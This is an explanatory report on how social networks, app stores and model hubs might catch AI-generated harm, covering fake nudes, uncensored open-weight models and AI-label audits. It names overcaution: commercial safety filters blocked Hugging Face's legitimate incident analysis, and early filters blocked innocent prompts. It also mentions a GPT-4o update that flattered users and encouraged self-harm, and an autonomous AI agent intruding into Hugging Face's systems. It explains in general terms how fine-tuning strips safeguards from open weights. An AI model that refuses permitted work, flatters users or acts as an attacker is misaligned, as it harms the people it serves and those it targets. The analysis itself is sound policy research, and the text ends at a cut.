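# Social networks, app stores and model hubs as a second line of defence against AI-generated harm

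## Where distribution platforms stand between an AI system and a harm

AI companies guard against misuse mainly inside their own products. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor customer accounts for signs of abuse. Each of these safeguards sometimes fails. The usual remedy is defence in depth, which *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes as layering several imperfect safeguards so that a later one can catch what an earlier one missed.

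At least one other business usually stands between the developer of an AI system and the person harmed. Social networks spread AI-made pictures, app stores supply AI apps, and model hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai let anyone upload and download AI models. These are all distribution platforms, meaning services that carry AI content, apps or models from their makers to the public. They might act as a second line of defence. How well they can do this depends a great deal on where each one stands in the path to the harm and on what its operator can inspect there, which is a finished file for a social network, an app and its listing for an app store, and a set of weights for a model hub.

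### Why safeguards come off once the weights are public

Weights are the numbers inside a model that turn an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to these closed models. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. People often loosely call these models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that their training data and code mostly stay private. The same report puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Researchers can study open-weight models, firms can use them while keeping sensitive data on the premises, and speakers of small languages can adapt them.

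Publishing a model's weights moves control from the developer to whoever holds a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how this weakens safeguards and oversight. Filters are separate programs that run alongside a model, so someone who runs it at home can leave them out. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but further training can change them, and enough of it will undo any model's safeguards. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, because requests don't pass through its servers.

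A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

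Most people have neither the skill nor the motive to strip a model of its safeguards, but others can do it for them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They worry most about how these groups interact. A capable team strips a model once and uploads the result, typically to a model hub, where ordinary users download it ready to run.

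### The path of a fake nude

A fake nude of a high-school student can pass through all three kinds of platform. The path below is a composite because few real cases have been documented from start to finish.

The process starts with an image model whose developer has published the weights, such as a version of Stable Diffusion or Flux. Someone, often not the developer, then trains it further to make a new version, called a fine-tune. This is often cheap. Most fine-tuning is innocent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who trains a model on pictures of cows to get better images of livestock. The same approach can produce a likeness model, a small add-on that makes an image or video model reproduce one real person. The paper reports that this takes as few as 20 images and around 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The people depicted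 range from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

When the maker uploads the add-on to a hub, the hub's operator receives a file of numbers that looks much like any other, along with a web page that the uploader mostly wrote. Under the guidance in Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders describe a model's intended uses, limitations and training data, and name the base model it came from. The site can then show visitors whether the model is a fine-tune, an add-on, a compressed version or a merger of several models. Its software infers some of this, but the hub relies largely on what the uploader reports. A model's name may also obscure whom it depicts. Hawkins and colleagues counted a model as a likeness of a real actor even if its title gave only the character's name, such as "Walter White".

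A nudify tool is an app, site or model that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. A teenager who wants such an image will probably never visit a model hub, because these tools are easier to use. The maker of a nudify app can run an altered image model on a server and let users reach it through the app. App store reviewers get the app and its listing, which has a name, a description and some screenshots. The store can't see the pictures customers later make, because those pass between the phone and the app maker's server.

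Thorn, a child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 2% of them, or 24 people, said they had made a fake nude of someone else. Of those, 70% had downloaded the app from their device's app store and 71% had learned of their tools on social media. With so few people, the true percentages could be very different, but the results suggest that social networks can lead people to the tools as well as spread the images. Social networks may also supply the original photos. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, describes a case from October 2023 in which boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey ran classmates' social media photos through a nudify app and made explicit fakes of more than 30 girls.

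Once the picture is shared, it is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that covers both real and AI-generated pictures. Because the girl is under 18, it is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The social network's operator has the finished file, the account that posted it, the caption and any complaints, while the model hub and the app store never see the image.

A file may carry a sign of its origin. Provenance metadata is data attached to the file that records how it was made, for example under the C2PA industry standard. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as a faint pattern across the pixels, that a detector can read. Bengio and colleagues warn that fairly simple processing can remove or forge these signals. Tse and colleagues add that nobody can enforce marking on open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can skip that step. Fakes from altered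 models are therefore the least likely to arrive with a label.

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 American teenagers in the autumn of 2025. Of those who had seen sexual content they took to be AI-generated, 82% had seen it on social media and 41% on pornography sites. Social networks may therefore have a chance to catch it, but it is often shared in ways that are harder to monitor. Among teenagers who had shared such content or knew someone who had, the most common channels were disappearing posts (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%). Operators have little time to check posts that disappear, and they cannot read files sent in end-to-end encrypted chats.

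Some AI systems can cause harm without going through a distribution platform. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* describes an Iowa case in which boys used an "undressing" website, which requires no app store, against roughly 50 classmates. One of the girls targeted eventually began attending school online.

### The path of an altered language model

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight text chatbot that refuses to write malware. Someone alters it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uploads this "uncensored" model to Hugging Face. Hugging Face receives the weights and a page describing the model, which often says openly that the model is uncensored. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found thousands of these models, largely by searching the site for words that suggest a model is uncensored.

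Someone other than the maker usually repackages the model next, converting it into a different file format, generally a compressed one that fits on an ordinary computer, and uploading it again. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the people who make uncensored models also repackage them, and saw no sign of coordination between makers and repackagers. Repackaging is not suspicious in itself, and Hugging Face advises uploaders to consider offering compressed versions, on separate pages, for people with limited computing power. But when an operator takes down the original, the copies stay online, some of them on other companies' sites.

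An application developer then gets a copy of the model. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, 10a Labs counted 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It judged a quarter of them (411) to be explicitly malicious software for hacking, fraud, malware and the like. The rest could be used for good or bad ends. Of all these applications, 43% mention Ollama, a separate registry from which a program can fetch a model with a single command, and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Users can also reach a model through Telegram, a messaging service that 110 of the applications mention, and chat with it there without handling a file.

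*Consiglieres in the Shadow (2025)* describes criminals who run uncensored models behind their own malicious services. The victim might be a company whose staff open a well-written phishing email. By then the model is on the attacker's machine or a rented server, where the model hub it was downloaded from can't monitor its use.

A hub operator can see more when the model runs on the hub's own site. A hosted demo, which Hugging Face calls a Space, lets visitors use a model in the browser without downloading it. The operator can switch the demo off and could, in principle, inspect its output.

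This difference mattered in an early case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, let the resulting bot post there over 30,000 times, and put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model up with stronger warnings but removing the in-browser version and one-click deployment, which would have kept out less technical visitors. The staff later blocked access completely.

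One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale think it is also a kind of content, since it can reproduce material from its training data. This makes a model harder to moderate than a post or a photo, because the moderator often cannot see the training data and has to guess how people will use the model.

### Harms that need an audience and harms that need one capable user

A deepfake of a politician, a fake nude in a school or a propaganda campaign does most of its damage because people see it, and it tends to spread through services that employ moderators. A cyberattack, or help with building a weapon, needs only one person who gets a useful answer and can act on it, and that answer may never appear on a social network. A model hub may then be the only platform involved, and its operator has to decide whether to allow a file before any harm has happened, when the same file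 might equally interest a security researcher.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the risks spread internationally and irreversibly after release. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models take so much computing power to run and alter that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Those actors presumably have the least need of a hub to find a model. A hub probably has the most influence over people who would misuse a ready-to-run model but could not, or would not bother to, prepare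 one themselves.

Some cases are hard to assign to either kind of harm. Of the 24 makers of fake nudes in Thorn's survey, 27% said they had never shared the image with anyone. No social network could have caught those images, and the young people Thorn surveyed tended to see a violation in the image's existence as well as in people viewing it. Fraud is also hard to classify, because a scam message needs only one reader but has to reach that reader over somebody's network.

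### A formula for harm averted

It helps to keep apart the several things that have to go right. The following formula is this report's own and comes from no published study:

share of harm averted = share passing through the platform × share detected × share acted on in time × (1 − displacement)

Displacement is the share of blocked activity that continues by another route, for example when a platform removes someone's post and they send the picture by private message instead. Each factor applies to what remains after the previous one.

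Take some invented numbers. People make 1,000 harmful images, and 800 of them pass through a certain social network. Its systems detect half of those, 400, and its moderators act on 360 before the images have spread. In 60% of these cases the poster gets the picture to the same audience some other way. That leaves 144 averted:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.144

The network could truthfully announce that it acts promptly on 90% of what it detects, even though it would avert only about 14% of the harm. Perfect detection would double that to about 29%. Cutting displacement from 60% to 20% would have the same effect, though companies say far less about displacement than about detection.

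Real values are hard to find. Common Sense Media's 82% doesn't measure the first factor, because it counts teenagers who had ever seen such content on social media rather than the share of images that passed through it. Thorn's 27% suggests a limit on how much social networks can prevent. If that many makers never share their images, even a flawless social network would have no effect on roughly a quarter of them.

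Platforms can also work in series. If a hub prevented 14.4% of some harm and a social network prevented 14.4% of the remainder, together they would prevent about 27%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who get past one barrier are on average more determined than those it stops.

The formula counts every item as equally harmful, although an image that a whole school sees does more harm than one that nobody opens. It also leaves out the innocent material that platforms remove by mistake. Its terms mean different things on different platforms. For a social network, "in time" means before the audience sees the item, while for a model hub it means before the first stranger saves or repackages the weights. After that, displacement among determined users may come close to 1, and high scores on the other factors would then make very little difference.

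## The arguments for and against making platforms responsible

A platform operator can sometimes stop AI-generated harm, but that doesn't mean it should have to. "Responsible" might mean that a social network has to remove a fake nude when the person in it complains, or that a model hub has to predict what strangers will do with a file of weights. Many arguments that suit one of these duties apply poorly to the other.

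### Harm depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main argument for putting defences outside the model. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) uses the example of phishing, where a criminal emails someone under a false identity to get them to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The file does the damage, and the model was never given it. A developer therefore couldn't prevent a model from writing phishing emails without also preventing it from writing ordinary ones.

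Disinformation raises the same problem. Propagandists can have a model summarise true news stories, then add the misleading framing themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and browser warnings, and for influence campaigns it means finding bot accounts on social networks. A phishing attacker might scan social media profiles, pick targets, write each one a personal message and then use the passwords that come back. Most of these steps look like ordinary tasks, and only the attacker's own program connects them. Developers could give a model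 more information about its users to help it judge their intent, but other attackers could then steal that personal data.

Spam filtering suggests that an intermediary can be good at blocking harmful content. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in filtering it.

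All this is a good reason to ask social networks to act, since they see the finished picture and how someone is using it, but a much weaker reason to ask model hubs. A hub's operator receives the weights before most people have used them, and knows no more about the eventual phishing email than the developer did. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can get powerful models, including bans on open-weight models and limits on fine-tuning, but they want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A hub could presumably meet such standards for hosted demos but not for downloads.

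Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for exceptions. AI-generated CSAM is harmful however it is used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. They originally listed NCII as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. A developer who wants to prevent NCII at the model level has to block all nudes. They think that restriction is worth accepting, unlike blocking all emails.

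Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose between them. The disagreement seems smaller than the two titles suggest. Some models also come with evidence of their intended use. If a hub moderator finds a likeness model of a private Instagram user with sexual sample images attached, there is little doubt about its purpose.

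### Intervening earlier or later

Anderljung and Hazell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, break misuse into steps they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities they need and misuses them, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Society can therefore restrict capabilities, mitigate the harm or respond to it afterwards, for instance by prosecuting the culprit.

A social network mitigates harm when it removes a fake nude, but platforms restrict a capability when a model hub removes the model that made the image or an app store rejects a nudify app. Platforms also control some capabilities unrelated to AI. For example, an influence campaign needs accounts that look genuine, so a social network can obstruct it by checking identity documents or charging a small fee, without having to detect AI-written posts.

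Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later interventions, because whoever makes them has more facts to go on. Nearly every restriction on misuse also gets in the way of legitimate use, and they suggest judging this trade-off by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

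They invert the Targetedness Ratio at one point in the text, but in their equation a higher number is better. If "effect" means the fraction of harm or value that the restriction removes, the product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost. A restriction is then worth having when the product is above 1, ignoring running costs.

Suppose people use a certain group of models on a hub 10,000 times for good purposes and 100 times for bad ones, and each misuse does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.5, so these models do twice as much good as harm. The hub then introduces a filter that removes the models behind 60% of the misuses and 2% of the legitimate uses. Displacement is 60%, so blocking a misuse removes only 40% of its harm on average, while legitimate users lose 80% of the value of what the filter blocks. With these invented numbers the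 Targetedness Ratio is 15:

(0.6 ÷ 0.02) × (0.4 ÷ 0.8) = 15

The product is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the filter is well worth having. But if it mistakenly removed the models behind 20% of legitimate uses instead of 2%, the product would fall to 0.75 and the hub would do more harm than good. The rate of mistakes matters a lot when legitimate use is 100 times as common as misuse.

Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting capabilities in some cases, such as when later measures are too weak for the harm at stake. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting in a drug-discovery program, ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins. The program predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Social network moderators could not have intervened. However, Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on chemicals and chemical synthesis probably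 matter more here than controls on the software.

Another case is a tool with hardly any good uses, such as DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photos. Its Value Ratio is so high that removing the app does more good than harm, even if done clumsily. This is a better argument for giving model hubs duties than the argument from context, but it covers only models with a narrow, harmful purpose. It does not justify removing a general language model just because some people will use it to write scams.

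### The cheapest place to prevent harm

Platforms rarely intend the harm done through them, but one reason to hold them responsible is that they may be able to prevent it more cheaply than anyone else. Anderljung and Hazell point to a US law, the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50. The law gives banks a reason to invest in stopping fraud, even though they don't commit it.

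eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes model hubs as gatekeepers for powerful AI models, in much the way that app stores are for apps. It reports that Australians downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make CSAM, some of it depicting real children and survivors of sexual abuse. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, wants to act against consumer tools, the models behind them and the sites that host those models, all at once. After eSafety raised its concerns, Hugging Face began requiring account holders to reduce the risk of such misuse of the models they upload. The company had already accepted some responsibility in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), which acknowledges that a host can amplify harm.

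Model hubs are only partly comparable to app stores. Many phone owners have no easy way to install an app except through the store, while anyone can put a model file on an ordinary website.

### What an operator can learn from the weights

The most basic objection is that an operator can't tell from a model's weights what people will do with it. Gorwa and Veale treat a model as both content and a tool, and find difficulties with each. On the content side, they cite research showing that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. They think that if a simple prompt reproduces an illegal text or picture, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that item.

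Other content appears only when a model combines separate pieces of data, a process called semantic reconstruction. An audio model might produce someone's voice speaking words they never said. A language model might assemble a biography from facts scattered across many pages, mixing a person's professional profile with posts from their student days. An operator who could read all of the training data might still miss the problem, because no single document contains it.

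Gorwa and Veale describe three ways to judge a model as a tool. A moderator can look at its maker's intended use, at misuse that has already happened, or at misuse that is possible or likely. They compare these with the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Intended use is the easiest to judge, because the model's title and description often reveal it. To judge the others, a hub needs staff who can follow events outside the site, weigh evidence of harm and anticipate what a model could do. Social networks make such decisions only occasionally, for instance when they consider removing a political leader's account because of possible violence offline.

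This is a strong objection to making hubs liable for every possible use, since almost any capable general model could be used for some kind of harm. It is a weaker objection to acting on intended use, because uploaders often disclose it. Makers of uncensored models, for instance, often advertise them as such. If hubs acted on those descriptions, some uploaders would write vaguer ones, but casual users would then have more trouble finding the models. Hubs can also act on a complaint that comes with evidence of misuse, even if they didn't predict that misuse.

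### Mistaken removals and private power

A platform that fears punishment for leaving harmful material up may remove too much. Early prompt filters show how crude the mistakes can be. When Anderljung and Hazell wrote, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 blocked requests for a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat announcing a campaign. They noted that a filter might block "breast stroke" but allow a violent scene if the prompt described a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid". They expected such filters to block many more innocent requests than harmful ones, though they expected the technology to improve.

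Mistakes on a hub can do more harm, because removing a model removes everything people could have made with it. A model that imitates a politician can produce satire as well as disinformation. One that generates nudes can make lawful erotica for adults, and one that produces hate speech can help researchers build better detectors.

Platforms can also take milder steps than removing a model. In its 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of openness and listed options such as showing a model less prominently or making users request access. Researchers could still get the model, but so could anyone who lied convincingly on the request form. How much protection a request system gives depends on who checks the requests.

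Another worry is that a few companies would end up deciding what people may say or study. Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, because so many research groups publish there. AI developers already make such choices about their own products. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were moving towards giving only selected users access to their most capable hacking models, which lets them help decide which defenders get the best tools.

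Governments can also misuse a chokepoint. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of measures that are imposed before there is evidence of harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

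By those standards, an ordinary law that makes social networks remove a fake nude after a complaint is fairly modest, because it applies only after the harm has happened. An emergency order making hubs delete every capable open-weight model would have all the features Kapoor and Narayanan dislike.

But platforms already have much of this power and use it at their own discretion. Gorwa and Veale suggest that lawmakers could set standards for complaints, due process and transparency on model hubs. Uploaders would be better off if they had a right to be told why their model was removed and to appeal.

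Duties might also favour the largest platforms. Hugging Face could probably afford to test risky uploads, while a small competitor might have to close. Of the 11 model-sharing sites that Gorwa and Veale identified in November 2023, nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face and GitHub had rules that explicitly went beyond a model's outputs and use.

Lawmakers could require every site to act on well-founded complaints and only the large ones to search for violations. This would reduce the burden on small sites but leave them as a refuge for harmful models that nobody reports.

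### Careless developers and determined users

Developers may put less effort into their own safeguards if they can expect somebody else to catch the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer already has little reason to investigate misuse it can't prevent, because it would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous tool. Relying on later defences also shifts burdens onto everyone else. For example, people have to change how they judge whether a video is real now that any video might be AI-generated. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers, who profit from the good uses, have a moral duty to bear some of these burdens.

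This seems a good reason to keep duties on developers but not to exempt platforms, because developers' work makes a platform's job easier. Developers of closed models can watermark their output so that social networks can detect it. For open-weight models, Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a developer could train a detector for the model's output and keep the detector private, which would make it harder for forgers to test their fakes against it. They want developers to release image and text generators widely only once safeguards like these exist.

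Another objection is displacement, meaning that people blocked from one tool may move to another. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to powerful AI gains at most a few months, because the techniques are well known and open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. That may be true of a government or a professional criminal group, but it's less convincing for a teenager with a classmate's photo, who may give up if the first few tools don't work. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about toxins, arguing that it is worth reducing the number of people who can cause harm even if some can still train their own models.

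After a warning from eSafety, a British company withdrew three nudify services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month. eSafety expects fewer victims in schools as a result. The benefit depends heavily on how many of those visitors switched to other services. eSafety gives no figure for this, but researchers have begun to measure such switching for likeness models.

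### When safeguards blocked a defender

Many security experts worry that restrictions on AI mostly hurt the people defending against attacks. In June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to reverse its limits on access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They could point to a concrete example a month later, when Hugging Face was attacked.

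Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion carried out by an autonomous AI agent. The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. To investigate, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own infrastructure. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

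People drew different lessons from the incident. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini notes that his business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face was more cautious. It wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

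The incident shows that safeguards can delay a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but not that they help attackers more than defenders overall. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial one. The number of other attacks the same filters had stopped is also unknown.

The case is also weaker evidence about model hubs than it might seem. The filters that got in the way belonged to AI developers, so the failure was in the first line of defence. A rule that kept all highly capable open-weight models off hubs might have left Hugging Face without a good alternative. But bans on nudify models, likeness models of private people or uncensored fine-tunes would have made no difference, because the company used Z.AI's own release.

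Few victims could use GLM-5.2 against an attacker, as Hugging Face did. The model has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), and most of the schools and hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about would struggle to run it. They may do better with commercial models whose filters make fewer mistakes, which SiliconANGLE reports Anthropic was working on, or with programmes that give verified defenders wider access. Under those programmes, AI companies would decide who counts as a defender.

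## How social networks detect and label AI-generated media

Looking at a picture is no longer a reliable way to tell whether AI made it. The large social networks depend mostly on signals from the company whose generator made the file or from the person who uploads it. If the network's software recognises a signal, it adds a label such as "AI info" to the post. Labels can help against deception, but they do little for the victim of a fake nude, who suffers whether or not viewers know the picture is fake.

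### What the generator attaches

OpenAI adds metadata to videos made with its commercial generator, Sora, before users receive the files. The metadata follows the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this metadata, called a manifest, as a signed set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A cryptographic link ties the manifest to its file, so nobody can alter it or move it to another file without detection. Some cameras also add manifests, starting with a Leica model in 2023.

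A file can also carry a much simpler tag, a field called Digital Source Type that can record that AI made a picture. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, defines this field. According to IPTC (2026), Meta AI writes it into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA manifest.

All this metadata describes a file's history. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes this history from authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully represents real events. A photo of a staged scene can have a valid manifest, and a missing manifest does not prove that content is inauthentic, because using the standard is optional.

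Some generators also add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which works on images, video and sound. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, while Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

Watermarks survive more handling than metadata does, because they are part of the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests combining the two by putting a pointer to the C2PA record in the watermark, so that software can recover the record after somebody strips the metadata. But EBU found that Google's detector missed a generated image in a photo of the screen displaying it, and cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. A forger may also be able to copy a valid watermark onto another picture, which would make the detector report the wrong origin.

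Files from open-weight generators may carry neither signal, a gap that *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) also points out.

### What the network reads and what it discards

AI-generated media often loses its metadata before it is uploaded. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that just saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere removed the metadata that many networks rely on. Cropping the video also removed it. A screenshot lacks the original's metadata too, because it is a new file.

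If the metadata does reach the network, the network's software still has to check for the right type. In March 2026, IPTC concluded that Instagram seemed to check the Digital Source Type field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the opposite. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked for both but could read only OpenAI's manifests, because Google's were more complex. IPTC recommends that generators include both the field and a manifest.

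Many networks then convert the upload to their own format, which tends to discard the metadata. A network can still show a label if its software read the manifest before converting the file, but anyone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere passes on a copy without the metadata. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked this by downloading their own test posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

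When a file has no readable signal, a network can use a classifier, which is software trained to recognise AI-generated content from the picture itself. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes Pinterest as saying it uses classifiers alongside metadata. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that from May 2026 it would label videos in which its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, even if the creator had not declared any. It has given few details of how this detection works.

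The networks also ask uploaders to declare AI content. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram require this for realistic material, while X makes it optional. Until December 2026, Instagram's rule covered video and audio but not still images. A help page from Meta, which owns Instagram, gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label. Creators had added roughly 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, but uploaders who want to deceive people have a reason not to declare AI content.

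### How often a label appears

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test in which the newspaper made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA manifest, and posted it to eight networks with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open. One clip can't show how often a network fails, but this one should have been easy to label, since the manifest was intact when uploaded and nobody had tried to hide where the video came from.

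Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The networks correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

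Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every network except Instagram had improved. Whether a label appeared depended on the generator, the network and the device used for the upload. Some failures began with the generators. Meta, for instance, did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

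That September, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten widely used generators, posted them to four networks and waited 24 hours. The networks labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Network | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
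| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The two audits used different mixes of generators, and the second was small, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But Instagram's rise is probably real, because in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose output it had mostly missed in March. Either Instagram now reads more signals, or those companies now write signals that it recognises.

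Large gaps remained. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, and X missed an image from Meta AI. Files from the video company Kling AI carried metadata, but only one of their seven uploads got a label. YouTube did label a video from another generator, Luma, that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal; YouTube's new classifier may have caught it.

AI-generated media is harder to detect in real posts, because people may have edited it, captured it from a screen or removed the signals on purpose. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts by searching for topical words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and for words about AI, then examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 from topical searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, realistic fakes that a viewer could take for authentic. Only 14 of these (33%) had the network's AI label, and creators may have added some of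 those labels themselves. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

With only 43 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers also counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Still, the gap between 61% and 33% is what one would expect from a system that depends on intact signals. TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026), but readers can't tell from that total how many AI-generated posts went unlabelled.

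A viewer who suspects that an unlabelled post is AI-generated can try a detector from the company whose generator might have made it. In August 2026, as laws in California and the EU began to require such detectors, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that identified all the images from its own generator. Most of these detectors also recognise only one company's output, so the viewer has to guess the generator or try several detectors.

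### Real photographs labelled as AI

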